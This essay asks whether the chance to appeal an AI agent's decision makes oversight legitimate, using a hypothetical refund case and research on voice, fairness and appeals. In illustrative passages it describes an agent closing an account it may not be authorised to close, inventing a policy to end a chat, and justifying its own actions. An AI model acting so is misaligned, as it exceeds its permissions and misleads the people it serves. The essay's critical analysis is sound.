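# Does the chance to contest an AI agent's decision make oversight more legitimate?

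## What it means to contest an AI agent's decision

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions or decides cases over several steps without a person approving each step. Companies use agents for work that clerks and moderators used to do, such as granting refunds, screening claims, closing accounts and removing posts. To contest an agent's decision is to challenge it, with reasons or evidence, and ask for a different result. Most writers on the subject agree that people should have that chance. They agree much less on why, because it could serve two separate purposes. It could get wrong decisions reversed, and it could lead people to accept decisions, whether right or wrong.

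A shopper orders headphones for €180 and opens an empty box. She asks for a refund in the retailer's chat. The retailer's AI agent looks up the order, reads the courier's record of the parcel's weight, finds four earlier refund claims on her account in six months, and refuses the refund. It then closes her account for suspected abuse of the returns policy, and she loses €40 of store credit.

The shopper is imaginary, but companies can already buy agents with this kind of authority. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes customer-service agents from Amazon Web Services that check an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund themselves. They bring in a person only when the refund exceeds a limit the company has set or the case calls for human judgement. In Wheatley's examples the agent grants the refund, but an agent that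 decides whether to pay will sometimes refuse, and people contest the refusals.

### Voice, explanation, dispute, appeal and recourse

"Contest" is a loose word, and at least five different things can pass for it in the shopper's case.

Before refusing, the agent could have asked her about the earlier claims. She would have answered that three of the four were for goods the retailer had recalled. Asking would have given her voice, which is the chance to put one's view to the decision-maker, before or after the decision, with or without the power to change it. So a retailer that listens carefully but never changes its mind still gives its customers voice.

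An explanation is information for the decision subject (the person the decision affects) about how or why the decision was made. The agent might tell the shopper, for example, that it refuses refunds to accounts with more than three claims in six months. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, distinguishes this from a justification, which gives reasons why the result is acceptable. In his example of a bank that declines a loan, the explanation is that the applicant's debt is too high relative to income, and the justification is that the bank's lending policy forbids such loans and so protects applicants from debt they cannot afford. An applicant can dispute the facts or the norm. So can the shopper, who might say that the count is wrong or that counting claims is a poor way to catch cheats. But the explanation alone gives her no way to raise either objection. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues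 (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, write that without contestability, explanations "remain passive information".

She can dispute the decision with the agent in the same conversation. She attaches the recall notices, and the agent either runs its checks again or repeats its answer. The system that made the decision also handles the objection, and no person learns of it unless the retailer has arranged otherwise.

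An appeal is a request to reconsider a decision and possibly reverse it. Arguing with the agent in the chat is a weak form of appeal. A stronger form sends the case to a reviewer outside the conversation, such as an employee on the retailer's claims team who can see the agent's records and has the authority to pay.

Finally, the agent might advise her to open a new account and make no claims for six months. Researchers call this recourse, which means changing one's own facts to get a different result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse and contestation differ in more than their direction in time. Recourse is cooperative because the person treats the decision as sound and asks what she can do about it, while contestation is adversarial because she starts from the belief that something went wrong. The two also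 require different information. A rejected job applicant who wants recourse needs to know what she can change, such as doing one more internship. If she wants to contest the rejection, the useful fact may be one she cannot change, such as that the system would have accepted her had she been white. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the same distinction. An honest shopper who follows the agent's advice has, in effect, gone along with a finding that she is dishonest.

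*AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the design of agents, has a general scenario for contestability that combines the agent's explanation, the user's counter-evidence and a request for human review in a single "response". Legislators have separated such elements more carefully. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation names the right to express one's point of view separately from the right to contest the decision. A California rule that starts on 1 January 2027 concerns access to a person, and requires businesses to try to connect customers with one within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

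Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. The information need only be good enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the result. Moreira and colleagues define it much more broadly and include the power to influence a system's future decisions. The narrow definition leaves out something important for legitimacy, because the shopper could have excellent evidence that nobody is obliged to look at. A better definition falls between the two. A decision is contestable if its subject can challenge it with reasons or evidence and get a reviewed result. On that definition, the decision to refuse the shopper is contestable only if a review follows her challenge, whatever the outcome of the review.

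### Correct, fair and legitimate

One way to judge whether the refusal was correct, proposed by Freiesleben and colleagues, is to hold the retailer to its own standards. Suppose the retailer's policy is to refund customers whose goods never arrived. Let *y* = 1 if the headphones never arrived and *y* = 0 if they did. The "normatively correct" decision is to refund exactly when *y* = 1. The retailer cannot observe *y*, so it relies on features *x*, such as the parcel's weight and the customer's history, and refunds when the probability *p*(*x*) that the goods never arrived exceeds a threshold *τ*. A decision that follows this rule, with the true features and the true probability, is "epistemically correct". The agent's decision uses an estimate of the probability and the features the retailer has on file, and both can be wrong.

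In this example, the retailer gives a refund only if the probability that the claim is genuine is at least 0.7. In the first version, a thief emptied the box after the courier weighed it, and 60 per cent of such claims are genuine among customers with the shopper's true record. Refusing her is epistemically correct, because the retailer followed a rule it could defend, but normatively incorrect, because it kept the money of someone who received nothing. In the second version, the courier filed the weight of a different parcel, and the right weight would have raised the probability to 0.95. The refusal is then both epistemically and normatively incorrect, and correcting the weight in the file is enough to show this. From here on, "correct" has the stronger, normative sense of correct given what really happened.

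Whether the refusal seems fair is a separate matter. Procedural fairness is how fair people judge the process behind a decision to be, as distinct from its result. It also differs from outcome favourability, which is whether the person judging got what she wanted. The shopper is honest in every cell of the table, so only the facts and her treatment vary.

| | The refusal seems fair to her | The refusal seems unfair to her |
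|---|---|---|
| **The refusal is correct** | The headphones came in a second parcel, which her flatmate put in a cupboard. The agent asks for her account, shows her the delivery record and offers a review. She is annoyed but thinks the retailer treated her properly. | The headphones are in the same cupboard. The agent refuses in one line and ends the chat. She feels cheated, although the retailer owes her nothing. |
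| **The refusal is incorrect** | The headphones never arrived. A courteous reviewer hears her out and upholds the refusal, relying on the weight of another customer's parcel. She concludes that the retailer did its best. | The headphones never arrived. The agent refuses in one line and ends the chat. She feels cheated, and she is right. |

Researchers cannot distinguish the two cells on the left by surveying satisfied customers, or the two on the right by counting complaints.

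Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), traces the usual list of what makes a procedure seem fair to two sources. In studies of legal disputes published in 1975, Thibaut and Walker argued that people see a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns in an effort to influence the outcome. Voice and influence over the outcome have since become separate items on the list, and the shopper can have one without the other. Leventhal, writing in 1980 about how organisations allocate resources, added further rules. Consistency would mean that another customer with the same record gets the same answer. Lack of bias would mean that the agent doesn't treat customers from poorer postcodes more harshly, and accuracy would require that the weight on file is for her parcel. Correctability means that there is some way to change a wrong decision. Ethicality means that the procedure meets ordinary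 moral standards, which an agent would breach if, say, it invented a policy to end the conversation.

An appeal bears most directly on voice, influence and correctability. The shopper cannot inspect the courier's database, so her judgement of the procedure's accuracy may have little to do with its actual accuracy. Colquitt also describes later work that added respectful treatment and truthful reasons as aspects of fairness. An AI agent can produce respectful wording with almost no effort, which is one reason to be wary of treating it as a sign of anything else.

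Legitimacy has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that entitlement, whatever people believe. Neither follows from correctness. If the retailer had authorised its agent to refuse refunds but never to close accounts, the agent would have no right to close a fraudster's account, even if closing it were the correct result. The retailer may also apply its policy perfectly when no retailer should have that policy.

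The two senses are hard to keep apart in practice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) combines them when it describes contestation as "the lived experience of rightful rule: a credible second look", since rightful rule is normative and lived experience is psychological. A second look can seem credible to the person who asks for it even if it isn't any good, as the lower left cell of the table shows.

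### An appeal as oversight

Human oversight means that people can check, correct or stop an AI system's decisions. An appeal is also a form of oversight, but it is started by the person affected by the decision rather than by the supervisor people usually picture.

The difference is who picks the cases. Under the arrangement Wheatley describes, a case reaches a person when the refund is large or the matter calls for judgement. A €180 refusal that looks routine meets neither condition, so no one would see it. The shopper, however, knows what was in the box, which neither the agent nor its supervisors know. Her appeal provides that information and gets a person to look at a file that nobody would otherwise have opened. Moreira and colleagues point out that patterns of challenge can also reveal blind spots in a system's design. If forty customers of one courier depot appeal in the same week,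 the retailer has probably found a problem with the depot's scales.

But companies have reasons to want fewer of these files. Wheatley reports that Amazon's update includes tools for finding agents that force too many handoffs to humans. Many handoffs may well mean that an agent works poorly, but a company that treats every handoff as a failure will also discourage handoffs that find mistakes.

The parties to an appeal want different things from it. The deploying organisation, here the retailer, sets the policy and bears any losses from a reversal. Huang and Grote note that it may prefer that nobody detects an error, since detection can damage trust in it or expose it to liability. The developer, which built the agent, may be a separate company and may never hear of the case. The reviewer, who reconsiders the decision, may be an employee, an outside body or another AI model. The user gives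 the agent its instructions or talks to it. The shopper is both user and decision subject. If her flatmate shares the account, he is a decision subject too, because he also loses it, even if he never used the agent. Diakopoulos adds that the person complaining may lack the power to demand an answer, although tidy diagrams of contestation presuppose it. The operator can deny responsibility, withhold information or stall.

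### What an agent changes

Much of the thinking about contestability developed around scoring algorithms. A credit-scoring model takes an applicant's file and returns a single number, and the applicant disputes that number or what the bank did with it. With an AI agent, it is harder to identify what to dispute.

The agent made several decisions. It judged the weight record reliable and four claims suspicious, and it decided to refuse the refund and close the account. These decisions can fall in different cells of the table. If the headphones were in the cupboard all along, the refusal was correct, but closing the account for abuse was not, because the shopper made an honest mistake. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a short summary of a long run of actions can hide the point at which the decisive one occurred. A shopper who reads only "we were unable to process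 your request" may not discover for weeks that she has also lost her account.

The steps also happen quickly, so the closure may be complete before she has finished reading the refusal. Moreira and colleagues observe that people cannot challenge a system in real time when it acts faster than they can react. Their examples are trading bots and autonomous weapons, which depend on that speed. A retailer does not need it, and could hold every account closure for two days and lose very little.

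Some of an agent's actions are hard to undo. Shi and DiFranzo note that an issued refund, for example, may call for compensation rather than a simple reversal. The retailer can reopen the shopper's account, but it cannot deliver the cancelled birthday present on time. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. This is an argument for giving people a voice before the decision, since a later appeal may come too late to restore much.

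Unlike a credit score, an agent can also respond to an objection. It can ask for a photograph, consider it, and then change its decision or argue for it. This could make contesting a decision far easier than it has ever been, but the agent could also produce a fluent defence of whatever it has already done. Shi and DiFranzo describe the risk that the system that acted also supplies the explanation and the checking that justify its action.

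Designers of agents have written little in public about how people can contest an agent's decisions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty clearly showed the tools through which an agent acts. Only one clearly showed how a person could challenge an action and obtain review, and it concerned contestable AI in general rather than agents. The sample was hand-picked and a single coder did the main coding, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also reflect only what these documents disclose, and a retailer may describe its appeals process in its terms of service instead. Despite these limits, the gap between 40 documents and one is large.

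### What a hearing adds

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) notes that some scholars treat contestability as an intrinsic value of democratic societies, though far more treat it as a means to other ends, such as justice and autonomy. Suppose the shopper appeals, a reviewer reads everything she sends, and the refusal stands. Someone who thinks being heard matters in itself will say that she now has more reason to accept the decision, because the retailer gave her the hearing it owed her. If appeals matter only for the errors they correct, this one only took time and effort. A more suspicious observer will ask whether the box was really empty. If it was, the review has made a wrong decision easier to accept. Critics use the term "human-washing" for nominal human review that makes a flawed automated process look respectable in this way.

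## The view that being heard makes a decision legitimate

On this view, the retailer owed the shopper a hearing whether or not the box was empty.

American law recognizes something close to this idea. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered two Chicago pupils whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. The Court held that the pupils could recover damages for the missing hearing even if they had deserved the suspensions and a hearing would not have changed the outcome. In that case, they could recover no more than one dollar.

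The view combines a normative claim with a psychological one. The normative claim is that a decision-maker owes a hearing to the people it decides about, so even a correct decision is less legitimate without one. The psychological claim is that people value being heard for its own sake, not only because it might get them what they want. Either claim could be true without the other. People might have a right to a hearing even if most of them wouldn't miss it, and the value they place on being heard could explain why they see a decision as legitimate without showing that it is.

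### Why a decision-maker might owe a hearing

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller observed that each way of settling social questions gives the people affected a distinct way of taking part. Voters vote in elections, and the parties to a contract bargain. In adjudication, a party presents proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. Fuller held that this kind of participation is what makes a procedure adjudication, so anything that makes the participation meaningless also ruins the procedure. A party's arguments are useless if the judge has taken a bribe, and little more useful if an honest judge decides on grounds that neither side had a chance to argue.

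Fuller's standard is demanding because it requires a decision-maker whom a good argument could move. A retailer can let customers state their case without meeting it. But a retailer that is open to argument could reject every appeal and still meet the standard, if all its original refusals were correct.

Jeremy Waldron, also a legal philosopher, emphasizes the person more than the argument. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he contrasts applying a norm to a human being with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Unlike a house, a person has a view of what she did and how the norm applies to it, and respecting her dignity means treating her as someone who can explain herself. So an official who applies a rule to her without listening wrongs her, even if he applies it correctly.

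Waldron was writing about law, and most dealings with a retailer are unlike a trial. Nobody is insulted when a vending machine rejects a coin. His argument applies better to the shopper's case because the agent didn't just decline to pay her. It also closed her account for suspected abuse, which is an accusation, and someone accused has an obvious claim to answer.

Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997) is about power and doesn't depend on anyone feeling insulted. Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her affairs at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Interference stops being arbitrary when the powerful have to follow the interests and ideas of the people they affect. Nobody can consent separately to every decision a government makes, so Pettit concludes that people must be able to contest those decisions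 effectively. This ability protects even people who never use it, because an official who may have to answer a challenge has a reason to behave well from the start.

How well this carries over to companies depends on how easily a customer can leave. The shopper can buy her next headphones elsewhere, but a trader who earns his whole living through one online marketplace can't easily leave it. If the marketplace's agent can close his account without appeal, his position is much closer to the one Pettit describes.

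None of these arguments supports a hearing in which nobody listens. Fuller and Pettit both argue that a hearing's worth depends on its power to change the result. Waldron comes closest to holding that being heard matters in itself, but even he requires somebody to pay attention to what the person says.

### Why people might care about one

Psychologists have mostly studied what people value rather than what they are owed. They have two main explanations of why people like having a voice.

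The older one comes from Thibaut and Walker's studies of legal disputes. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, explain, Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, which is how far people can present evidence on their own behalf, from decision control, which is a say in the decision itself. People who lack decision control can still want process control, for a simple reason:

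1. People want decisions to go their way.
2. Presenting their own evidence seems to make that more likely.
3. So they judge a procedure fairer when it lets them present their evidence.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in 1988, which they called the group-value model:

1. People care whether the groups they belong to regard them as full members.
2. They infer their standing from the way the group's authorities treat them.
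3. An invitation to speak suggests that the authorities think their opinions worth hearing.
4. So they value the invitation even when it can't change the decision.

In the group-value model, a hearing gives people what the political scientist Robert Lane called a "dignity good", something they want from an institution besides whatever it hands out.

Thibaut and Walker's explanation predicts that someone who knows speaking can't affect the result won't value the chance to speak, while Lind and Tyler's predicts that she still will to some degree.

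### Speaking after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley ran the best-known test of this view in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set a work goal for 179 male undergraduates to meet. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also gave some students relevant information about the task, some irrelevant information and some none, which made nine groups.

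Students who spoke only after the decision rated the procedure as fairer than students who never spoke, even though it was too late to change the goal. Students who spoke beforehand gave higher ratings still, and relevant information also raised ratings. Students' sense of control statistically explained some of the effect of voice on perceived fairness, but not all of it, so the researchers concluded that people value voice both for what it can get them and for other reasons.

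The extra benefit of speaking beforehand is hard to interpret because students in that condition saw the goal fall from 12 to 10 after they gave their views, which made it look as though speaking had worked. The experiment can't show whether the timing or the concession raised their ratings.

Comparing the students who spoke afterwards with those who never spoke avoids this problem but has a smaller one. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point to evidence that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect what they get. A few questionnaire items about control may also fail to capture all the control students felt, and any effect of the unmeasured control would look like an effect of something else. So the experiment makes it likely that people value voice apart from its results, but it doesn't show how much.

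### Hoping to win and feeling valued

Hildreth and colleagues noticed that, in more than three decades of debate, nobody seemed to have let people have their say and then asked whether they expected to win. They had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to each student in the more creative half. Some of the students then had four minutes to argue that their ideas were more creative than other people's. The rest were told that the researchers normally asked for this argument but would skip it, and wrote about their home towns instead.

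The students who argued their case were more confident of winning than those who didn't, by about 0.65 standard deviations, even though half the students in the room would win whatever anyone wrote. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But confidence and perceived fairness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.035. If Thibaut and Walker's explanation were complete, the most confident students would have found the procedure fairest.

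A second experiment, with 355 people, added questions about whether the experimenter had made participants feel valued. It also added a group who wrote about their home towns without hearing that anyone got to argue a case. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 for people with voice, 6.28 for people who had never heard of the possibility, and 6.09 for people whom the experimenter had openly passed over. Feeling valued helped to explain the gap between people with voice and those passed over, but not the gap between people with voice and those who had never heard of the possibility. Hope of winning did not explain either gap.

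These results favour the group-value model, but they call for caution. Participants who felt valued also tended to call the procedure fair, with a correlation of 0.67, and both sets of answers may partly reflect a general feeling about the session. Some of the apparent benefit of voice may also be harm from being denied it, since people felt less valued when the experimenter passed them over than when nobody had mentioned a chance to speak. Winning also affected participants' overall reactions at the end more than voice did. Winners scored 0.66 points above losers, while people with voice scored 0.32 points above those the experimenter had passed over.

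In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska measured participants' reactions with money instead of fairness ratings, which cost nothing to give. The participants, mostly students in Cologne, worked in groups of three. One player did 12 tedious counting tasks and brought in 90 per cent of a €10 pot, and another did four tasks and brought in the rest. The third player had to divide the pot between them "in a fair way", and earned a flat fee whatever she decided.

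In some groups, the player who had done more work could first tell her which division he thought fair. In others, he could also add a written message of up to 800 characters, and in the rest he had to stay silent. Afterwards he received another €5 and could give her any part of it. He didn't yet know how she had divided the pot, so he stated how much he would give her for each of the 21 possible divisions.

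Players who had stayed silent gave about €0.52 on average, those who had named a division gave about €1.05, and those who could also write a message gave about €0.91. The difference between the last two amounts could easily be chance, so naming a division seems to have been enough to increase giving. Voice made players more generous even when they were going to get less than half the pot, though this effect was no longer reliable when they were going to get less than a quarter.

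The hope of a bigger share doesn't explain this result either. Players with voice felt that they had more influence, but they didn't expect to receive more. They earned about 12 per cent less in total than the silent players, partly because the dividers gave them less and partly because they gave more away themselves.

This result should be treated with some caution. The players were reacting to bad divisions they had only imagined, and it is easier to accept a bad outcome graciously before it happens. The effect also came entirely from the women, whose gifts more than doubled while the men's hardly changed. This difference between the sexes may not be general, because it emerged from exploring the data rather than from testing a prediction, and Lind, Kanfer and Earley had found an effect of voice in an all-male sample.

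The remaining problem is what the players counted as fair. Only one of the two workers could speak, which is a textbook example of an unfair procedure. But the players who could write a message tended to rate the procedure as fairer overall than the silent players did. When the researchers asked how fair it was from the other worker's point of view, this difference disappeared. People seem to be better at judging whether they were heard themselves than at noticing when someone else wasn't.

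### When speaking makes things worse

The psychologist Robert Folger's experiments in the late 1970s helped to show that a chance to speak can make people happier with the same result. He also described what he called the frustration effect, in which someone who speaks up and gets nothing for it may end up more resentful than someone who was never asked.

The effect of being heard seems to depend on who listens. Kleine and colleagues discuss experiments by Ong and others (2012) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Players were willing to accept less if they could first give their opinion to the experimenter, but held out for more if they could give it to the proposer. The results were less clear in an earlier study by Rankin, where players who had made requests rejected more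 offers overall but were less likely to reject an offer of any given size.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the proposer keeps whatever he doesn't offer, so the other player can see why he ignores a request. The person dividing the pot in Cologne had no such motive. A retailer that hears appeals against its own refusals is in the proposer's position, because it saves €180 each time it turns down a claim like the shopper's. A hearing that changes nothing may well annoy its customers more than no hearing would.

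"Having voice" can mean having the opportunity to speak, speaking, or having influence, and these can affect perceived fairness differently. *Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000), a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people found a procedure, while speaking did not. *Disentangling the effects of voice* (Avery and Quiñones, 2002), in which 102 undergraduates simulated planning an orientation week, separated the opportunity to speak from how much people spoke and whether it had any influence. Fairness ratings were lowest among students who had no official opportunity to speak, felt they had little opportunity, and spoke a great deal anyway without effect.

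Customers who argue with a customer-service chatbot can be in the same position as that last group. They can type as much as they like, even if the agent has no authority to change the decision. If customers react as the students did, a retailer would do better to end the chat and offer an appeal that can change the decision, which might reassure even customers who never use it.

The effect of being heard also depends on what people expect. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke reported in 1996 that people who expected no voice judged its absence fairer than an unexpected invitation to speak. This is surprising if being heard is good in itself, but less so if people take a broken expectation as a sign that something is wrong. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that silence about whether people will have a voice will hurt more where they normally expect one. People expect a court to hear them. Their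 expectations of a refund agent are probably still changing, so they could value the same hearing more or less in a few years.

How much people care about procedure also depends on the outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples, which included workers who had lost their jobs, litigants and students in laboratories. Fair treatment generally made the most difference to people who got a bad outcome. In one experiment they describe, Greenberg (1993) paid students either properly or too little for a clerical task, then gave them a chance to take money that wasn't theirs. The students stole most when he both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

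This pattern supports the view, because the people who lose are the ones whose acceptance is in doubt. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't calculate an average size for the effect, and they list several studies that found no such pattern or the reverse. They also show that self-interest could produce the pattern. People who lose today can be patient if a fair procedure gives them reason to expect better results in future.

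Neither that explanation nor the group-value model fits the shopper very well. The retailer has closed her account, so she may never deal with it again, and buying headphones from a company hardly makes her a member of it. People in laboratory experiments respond to being given a voice even by strangers they will never meet again, so the effect can't depend on a deep or lasting relationship. But much of the field evidence comes from employees and citizens, who have more at stake in their standing than most customers do.

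A fair hearing can even hurt people who lose, because without an unfair procedure to blame, they may blame themselves. In *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* (Brockner, Heuer and colleagues, 2002), 276 police officers described a recent encounter with a colleague. Officers who had come out of it well had higher self-esteem than those who had come out of it badly, but only if the colleague had treated them fairly. The effect was small, as the whole analysis explained about 3 per cent of the differences in self-esteem. Still, it suggests that an honest shopper who loses after a courteous review could start to wonder whether she really did mislay the headphones.

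The kind of question in dispute may also matter. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, recounts Thibaut and Walker's later theory, which separates disputes about truth from disputes about justice. They thought that a central decision-maker should control the evidence in purely scientific disputes, and that the parties should largely control it in legal ones. Sevier's own experiments suggest that the public classifies disputes differently. His participants thought that a "whodunit" murder case was mainly about truth, although it is a legal case. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal when its procedure suited the kind of question it had to answer.

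The shopper's case raises both kinds of question. One is factual, whether the box was empty, and she might be happiest with a reviewer who just obtained the right courier record. Her own account matters more to the other question, whether four claims in six months amount to abuse, because that is a judgement about her conduct. An appeal form with a single text box does not separate the two questions.

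Finally, an explanation may give people some of what they want from a hearing. Bies and Shapiro, in *Voice and Justification* (1988), found that justifying a decision to people raised their ratings of its fairness, separately from the effect of giving them voice. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a similar result from a manufacturing plant a year into a pay freeze. Hardship did less damage to employees' trust in management when management had explained how and why the freeze came about, even though the employees hadn't gained any say over their pay. An appeal that ends in a letter of reasons gives a customer both voice and justification, so her satisfaction with it is weak evidence that she valued the chance to speak.

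### Hearings before AI agents

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies this tradition to AI. He uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. He thinks good performance can't guarantee it, and that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. His remedy includes a right to contest, and he cites Tyler's work to claim that people accept decisions more readily when they have a voice, are treated neutrally and respectfully, and get reasons they can understand.

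Abiri argues that people should have a channel for appeals that is easy to find and use, and an impartial forum that works to short, published deadlines. A company's silence should not count as a refusal. He also wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when the reasons for a decision depend on it. He calls for a public register of appeals and the rule changes that follow from them. One of his tests of the arrangement is whether people can challenge decisions and "sometimes win".

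The essay is an argument and reports no new experiment. Its claim that people will accept AI decisions after a hearing rests on research about human authorities. Experiments with hearings conducted by algorithms, and field evidence on whether people then obey, are needed to show how much of that research carries over. Abiri also warns that appeals which never change anything teach the public that the process is a performance. That may be true over many appeals, but in a single encounter the Cologne players rewarded a hearing that had gained them nothing. A company might therefore benefit from hearings that never change its decisions for quite some time before its customers noticed.

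A further difficulty with Abiri's definition is that if legitimacy is a belief, anything that produces the belief produces legitimacy. Abiri himself cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which Chinese respondents saw a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even if the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair procedure had a larger effect than legal form. Fuller, Waldron and Pettit would all want to know whether people could argue with the censor before they called this legitimacy.

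Abiri is more cautious than many defenders of hearings about what an appeals process can justify. He observes that it can help justify how a company uses its power, but not its having that power in the first place. Even an excellent hearing for the shopper would not show that the retailer should judge its customers by counting their claims.

Another objection applies to any hearing before a machine. To respect someone's view is to regard her as a person whose account of herself counts. On the ordinary understanding of AI agents, they don't regard anybody as anything, however respectful their wording. One of the statements that Hildreth and colleagues used to measure feeling valued was "The experimenter cares about my well-being". People can sensibly agree or disagree with that about an experimenter. On this objection, a customer who agreed with it about an AI agent handling her refund would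 be mistaken, and a hearing whose value depends on that mistake is not worth much.

The natural reply is that the respect comes from the organisation, not the machine. A country that counts votes and abides by the result treats its citizens as people whose views matter, even though a ballot box has no regard for them. Similarly, a retailer shows some regard for its customers if it gives its agent the records and the authority to reverse a refusal, and then honours what the agent decides. It shows them very little if the agent can only chat sympathetically. The Cologne experiment gives this reply some support, since players responded to voice even when they could only send a number and received no courtesies in return, although they knew that a person would read the number.

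How far the reply succeeds depends on which argument for hearings it is meant to defend. Fuller requires a decision-maker that responds to proofs and arguments. An agent that reverses itself when shown the recall notices, but not when a fraudster merely pleads, could meet that condition, perhaps better than a tired clerk. Pettit requires a check on the retailer's power, and an agent that the retailer can reconfigure at will is a poor check, however well it responds to arguments. Waldron requires somebody to pay attention to the shopper as a person with something to say. The retailer can claim to do this through its agent, much as a government does through forms and officials, but officials eventually read the forms. If the agent settles every appeal without any employee seeing it, it is hard to say who at the retailer has heard the shopper.

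## The view that an appeal is worth the errors it corrects

On the instrumental view, an appeal makes an agent's decisions more legitimate only by making more of them correct. Who at the retailer heard the shopper, or whether anyone did, matters only if it affects whether she gets the €180 the retailer owes her. A hearing that doesn't change the decision therefore adds no legitimacy, and one that replaces a right decision with a wrong one does harm, even if the reviewer is courteous.

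On this view, an appeal makes oversight more legitimate only by correcting errors. A retailer is entitled to refuse a refund only when it owes nothing, so an appeal that reverses a wrong refusal stops the retailer from keeping money it has no right to. People who hold this view can still think that some correct decisions are illegitimate.

Leventhal's correctability rule is the closest idea to this view in the psychology of fairness, but it supports the view less than it may seem to. Leventhal was describing what makes a procedure seem fair to people. A retailer could also satisfy his rule just by having some way to change wrong decisions, while an instrumentalist wants to know how many the retailer actually changes.

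### Why the right people might appeal

The standard account of how appeals correct errors comes from Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard. His paper *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) asks why a legal system should pay for appeals when it could spend the money on better trials. Better trials cost more in every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases that someone appeals. Appeals are good value if those cases contain more than their share of errors. Shavell expected that they would, because people who lose a case often know something about whether the court got it wrong.

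His *Reply to a Comment* (1996) sets out the mechanism most simply. A person who loses compares her expected gain from an appeal with its cost. Reviewers reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones, so an appeal is worth more to someone with a genuine complaint. If an appeal costs less than it is worth to people with genuine complaints but more than it is worth to everyone else, only people with genuine complaints appeal.

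Suppose the retailer's reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals they see and 10 per cent of the right ones. An appeal over €180 is then worth €144 on average to a customer who really did receive an empty box, and €18 to one who is lying. If appealing takes an hour, and both value an hour at €30, only the honest customer appeals. The reviewers then see only wrong refusals, even though they didn't know beforehand which refusals were wrong.

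If appealing took only a minute, both customers would appeal, and the retailer could charge a fee that deterred only the one without a genuine complaint. If it cost more than €144, neither would appeal, and the retailer could offer a subsidy that persuaded only the one with a genuine complaint. Shavell shows that a suitable fee or subsidy always exists if everyone faces the same costs and an appeal is worth more to people with a genuine complaint.

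A short form can reduce the number of appeals, much as a fee can. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community of more than 29 million users whose volunteer moderators ban people and hear their appeals. The researchers randomly assigned 880 banned users who appealed either to the usual process or to a form with questions about their behaviour and the community's rules. Most people who completed the form needed about five minutes. The moderators received all 438 appeals made in the usual way and granted 48 of them. Only 131 of the 442 people in the other group finished the form, but the moderators granted 42 of their appeals. The form therefore cut the number of appeals the moderators had to review by 70 per cent, while losing few, if any, that would have succeeded.

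The form sorted people by how likely their appeals were to succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether their bans were wrong. The moderators wanted to know whether banned users had reflected on their behaviour, so some of the people they let back in may have deserved their bans.

### When the sorting fails

Shavell's mechanism depends on people knowing whether a decision was wrong. The shopper knows what was in her box, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know who else applied, so his decision to appeal depends more on his hopes than on whether the agent made a mistake.

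People also have to expect a good case to succeed. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model the decision to appeal and conclude that appeals courts will correct few errors if the parties are pessimistic enough about their chances. A customer who is certain that she is right may still not appeal if she assumes that the same bot will give her the same answer.

The sorting is also less accurate when people stand to gain different amounts. In the retailer's case, a €30 cost would deter an honest customer with a €20 claim but not a thief who says a €1,000 laptop never came. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of algorithmic property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, found that both appeals and the reductions they won rose steeply with the value of the property. The owner of an expensive house has more tax to save, so frequent appeals from rich neighbourhoods don't show that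 the algorithm misjudges homes there more often. In Cook County, the appeals shifted some of the gains from a fairer algorithm but didn't cancel them.

People who appeal do not pay for the reviewer's time. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, argues that this encourages too many appeals, and notes that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. He suggests letting people choose a cheap preliminary review, which would end hopeless appeals before they reached a full review.

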